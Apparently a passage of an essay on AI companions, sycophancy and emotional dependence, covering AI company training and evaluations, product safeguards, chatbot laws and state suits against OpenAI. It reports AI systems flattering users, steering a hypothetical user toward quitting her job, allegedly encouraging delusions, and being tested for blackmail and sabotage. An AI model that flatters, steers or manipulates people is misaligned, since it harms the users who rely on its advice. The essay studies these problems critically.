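This is encouraging for companions, since much of what they do is advise people on dilemmas. But the main tests concerned blackmail and sabotage, and a model that refuses to blackmail anyone can still tell the claims handler that she is right about everything. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that they tested a limited set of scenarios and don't fully understand why the methods work.

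Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the best of many datasets, and their own first attempt barely generalized. Success with one dataset gives a company little reason to assume that the next will work, so it has to test each one in conditions close to real use.

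Anthropic has also trained Claude against sycophancy when people push back, a situation companions will meet constantly. In conversations where people asked for personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of those where the person pushed back and 9% of the rest. It collected the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create fictional relationship problems. Claude writes two answers to each problem, and another copy of Claude grades how well they follow the constitution. The method targets the right problem, but if the grader shares the bias towards sycophancy, it will reward sycophantic answers. The pressure in these scenarios is also deliberate, whereas the claims handler applies it unintentionally over months.

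### Testing for reliance

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader found that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. The grader assessed only the model's responses, so the improvement doesn't show that users became less reliant.

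In one of its tests, Anthropic has a newer model continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm in which an older Claude model sometimes responded badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. The same approach would suit companions, because a new model often takes over a relationship that an old one began. A company could give its next model the claims handler's notes and her last twenty conversations, and check whether it continued the old model's slant.

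Reliance often can't be seen in a single conversation. In its research on disempowerment, Anthropic sensibly distinguishes a person who asks for direction on a minor matter, such as whether to send a message now, from one who delegates every decision. A grader who sees one conversation at a time can't always tell the two apart. If the claims handler asks her companion to check every email to her manager for three months, she may have stopped trusting her own judgement, though each request looks minor on its own.

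Slants have the same problem. Suppose a fair companion emphasises reasons for leaving in half of its conversations with her, and a slanted one does so in 55%. Over eighty conversations, that is 44 instead of 40, and chance alone commonly moves the count by four or five. Reviewers would need about 800 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant at the usual standard of statistical significance. Even a complete record of her spring wouldn't be enough, so a company would have to pool conversations from many users or run the same conversations through two versions of the companion.

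Detecting a slant doesn't show that it influenced anyone. To test its influence, a company would need to record users' views before they started, give some of them a different version of the companion or none, leave memory switched on, and ask again after the conversations had stopped. Such a study would be expensive but not unusual. Chai ran month-long comparisons to measure whether customers stayed, and a company could measure changes in people's decisions and friendships over the same length of time.

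### Safeguards in the product

Designers have suggested many features that could limit steering or dependence. The table covers seven of them.

| Safeguard | What it changes | State of the evidence | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals the user sets and can revise | Who decides what the companion works towards | Tested in coaching apps, but not as a protection against steering | The companion may keep pursuing a goal the user has outgrown |
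| A stated reason for each nudge | Whether the user can question the influence | Tested on printed forms and similar choices | Users may stop reading the reasons |
| Limits on initiative | How often the companion speaks first | Mostly proposals | The companion may stay silent when a warning would help |
| A log the user can inspect | Whether slow changes become visible | Proposed | It creates a detailed private record that others might obtain |
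| Delayed ratings | What training rewards | Tested mainly in simulation | People who have been influenced may approve of the influence |
| Break reminders | The length of one session | Widely used, with little evidence about dependence | They may annoy people or give false reassurance |
| A second opinion from a person | How many independent views the user hears | Indirect evidence from trials of loneliness and difficult conversations | Some people have nobody suitable to ask |

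User-set goals are the most practical place to start, because they give everyone a standard to judge the companion by. The companion should ask users from time to time whether those goals still apply.

Giving a reason for each nudge makes it more honest without necessarily making it weaker. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) told people completing forms about end-of-life care that a pre-selected option might influence them. The option still influenced them, and the warning did not significantly reduce its effect. This suggests that a reminder the claims handler asked for can be explained and still work, but also that a company could disclose a self-serving nudge and lose little by doing so.

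A limit on the companion's unprompted messages is simple to build. The claims handler might allow two a week and choose their subjects. The companion would then have to save them for what matters most. It might still have used both by the night she writes her resignation letter, unless she had exempted messages about such letters from the limit.

Much sycophancy arises because people rate an answer before they know how it turned out. Delayed ratings address this. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some AI shopping assistants on ratings given straight after the advice, and others on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. The assistants trained on the later ratings were better at getting people what they wanted. Shopping suits the method because a buyer soon discovers whether a television has the promised feature. Someone who resigned from her job on an AI companion's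 advice might need a year to judge it, and would never learn what would have happened if she had stayed.

Break reminders are likely to help only with very long sessions. If the claims handler's eighty conversations last twenty minutes each, a reminder every three hours will never appear. Allan Brooks could have received up to 100 reminders in his 300 hours with ChatGPT, but they probably wouldn't have broken the spiral, since his own requests for honest feedback hadn't. Reminders that the chatbot isn't human may also do little, because Cheng and colleagues found that telling people whether a reply came from an AI didn't change its effect on their judgement.

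Of the safeguards in the table, only a person with no stake in the company brings in a view from outside the conversation. The companion could suggest that the claims handler talk to her husband, and could help her prepare, as in the experiment by Dunn's team. But nobody seems to have tested whether a second opinion undoes months of one-sided advice. Much would depend on how she described her job to him, since by then she might repeat the companion's version of it.

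Several of these features would reduce the time people spend in the app, so a company that depends on engagement has a reason to leave them out, which is an argument for requiring them by law.

### What the laws require

Most of the new rules concern children, disclosure or emergencies. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 US states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. The table compares the main American rules with those of the European Union and China.

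| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | Duties most relevant to dependence and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In application since 2 February 2025 | Everyone | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of certain vulnerabilities |
| New York's first companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | All users | A protocol for suicidal users, and regular notices that the companion isn't human |
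| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | All users in part, with extra duties for minors | Disclosure, a suicide protocol, and break reminders for minors |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | All users | No design aimed at dependence, and action when it appears |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Minors | Time limits, safety plans and independent audits |
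| New York's S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Minors and users whose age is unchecked | No flattery, simulated relationships or other listed features |

New York's first law requires notices at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. For users known to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break. Technology Law's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety* gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which are used to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. Neither law would stop a companion from politely agreeing with an adult user for a year.

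California's second law goes further for children. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by LaCasse. OpenAI supported the bill. Alerts to parents could save lives, but they might also discourage some teenagers from confiding in a person or a chatbot.

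New York's second law is the only one in the table that names sycophancy. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) lists "flattery or sycophancy" among the law's 12 banned kinds of behaviour. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the banned behaviours also include simulating emotions, giving personal opinions, and using something a child confided the day before. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave them, much like the manipulative farewells in companion apps.

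New York's new law on chatbot features for minors covers more products than the state's first chatbot law, which exempts systems marketed mainly for efficiency or research. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the new law exempts a research or productivity tool only if it can't respond on other topics. General assistants can respond on other topics, so they are probably covered, although Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any particular product.

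Companies will have to check ages or withhold the banned features, so an adult who declines the check should get the version meant for children. The claims handler could in theory refuse to prove that she is over 18 and get a companion that isn't allowed to flatter her, but it might also not be allowed to remember what she told it the day before.

Enforcement will be difficult because courts will have to decide what counts as flattery, which researchers define in different ways. Gluck told LaCasse that it's "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might also remove ordinary encouragement, such as the praise a discouraged teenager may deserve for finally finishing an essay.

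Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering the slow steering of adults. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It can cover effects on behaviour that nobody intended, and the Act's introductory text includes harms that build up over time. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

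A regulator would still struggle to apply it to the claims handler, who would have to show that she wouldn't have resigned without the companion. One person's history can't establish that. The companion's habit of leaving out her good weeks might not count as a "purposefully manipulative" technique if it arose by accident in training. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and loneliness isn't listed.

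China's draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment on 27 December 2025, addresses dependence much more directly. It would bar providers from designing products with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or inducing dependence, and from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. These terms show what worried the regulator, but they may not match what companies must now do, because final rules often differ from consultation drafts.

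Under the draft, a provider would have to monitor people's emotions closely to detect dependence, and the same information would help it keep them attached. Compared with the American laws, the draft would give adults more protection from companions but leave them with less privacy from the companies that run them.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

US states can also use general consumer protection law, which covers people of all ages. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the eight states allege ChatGPT broke these laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe. They also allege that the chatbot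 encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. That reply is mainly about children, but the complaint also covers adults.

If the states win their deception claims, companies may have to be more careful about what they promise. For example, a company would take a legal risk by advertising its companion as an impartial adviser while training it to keep people talking. But the suits focus on severe, visible harm. An adult whose companion gradually talked her into leaving her job, and who is pleased with the decision, has no obvious reason to complain.
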